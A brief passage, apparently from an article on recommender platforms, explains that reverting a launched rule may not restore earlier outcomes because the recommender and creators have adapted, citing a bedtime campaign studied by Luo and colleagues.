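Switching back also may not restore the old outcome if the recommender has learned from the new rule, as in the bedtime campaign that Luo and colleagues studied. A platform that wants to be able to reverse a launch should save a copy of the recommender beforehand, although it can't undo what creators have learned about which titles work.
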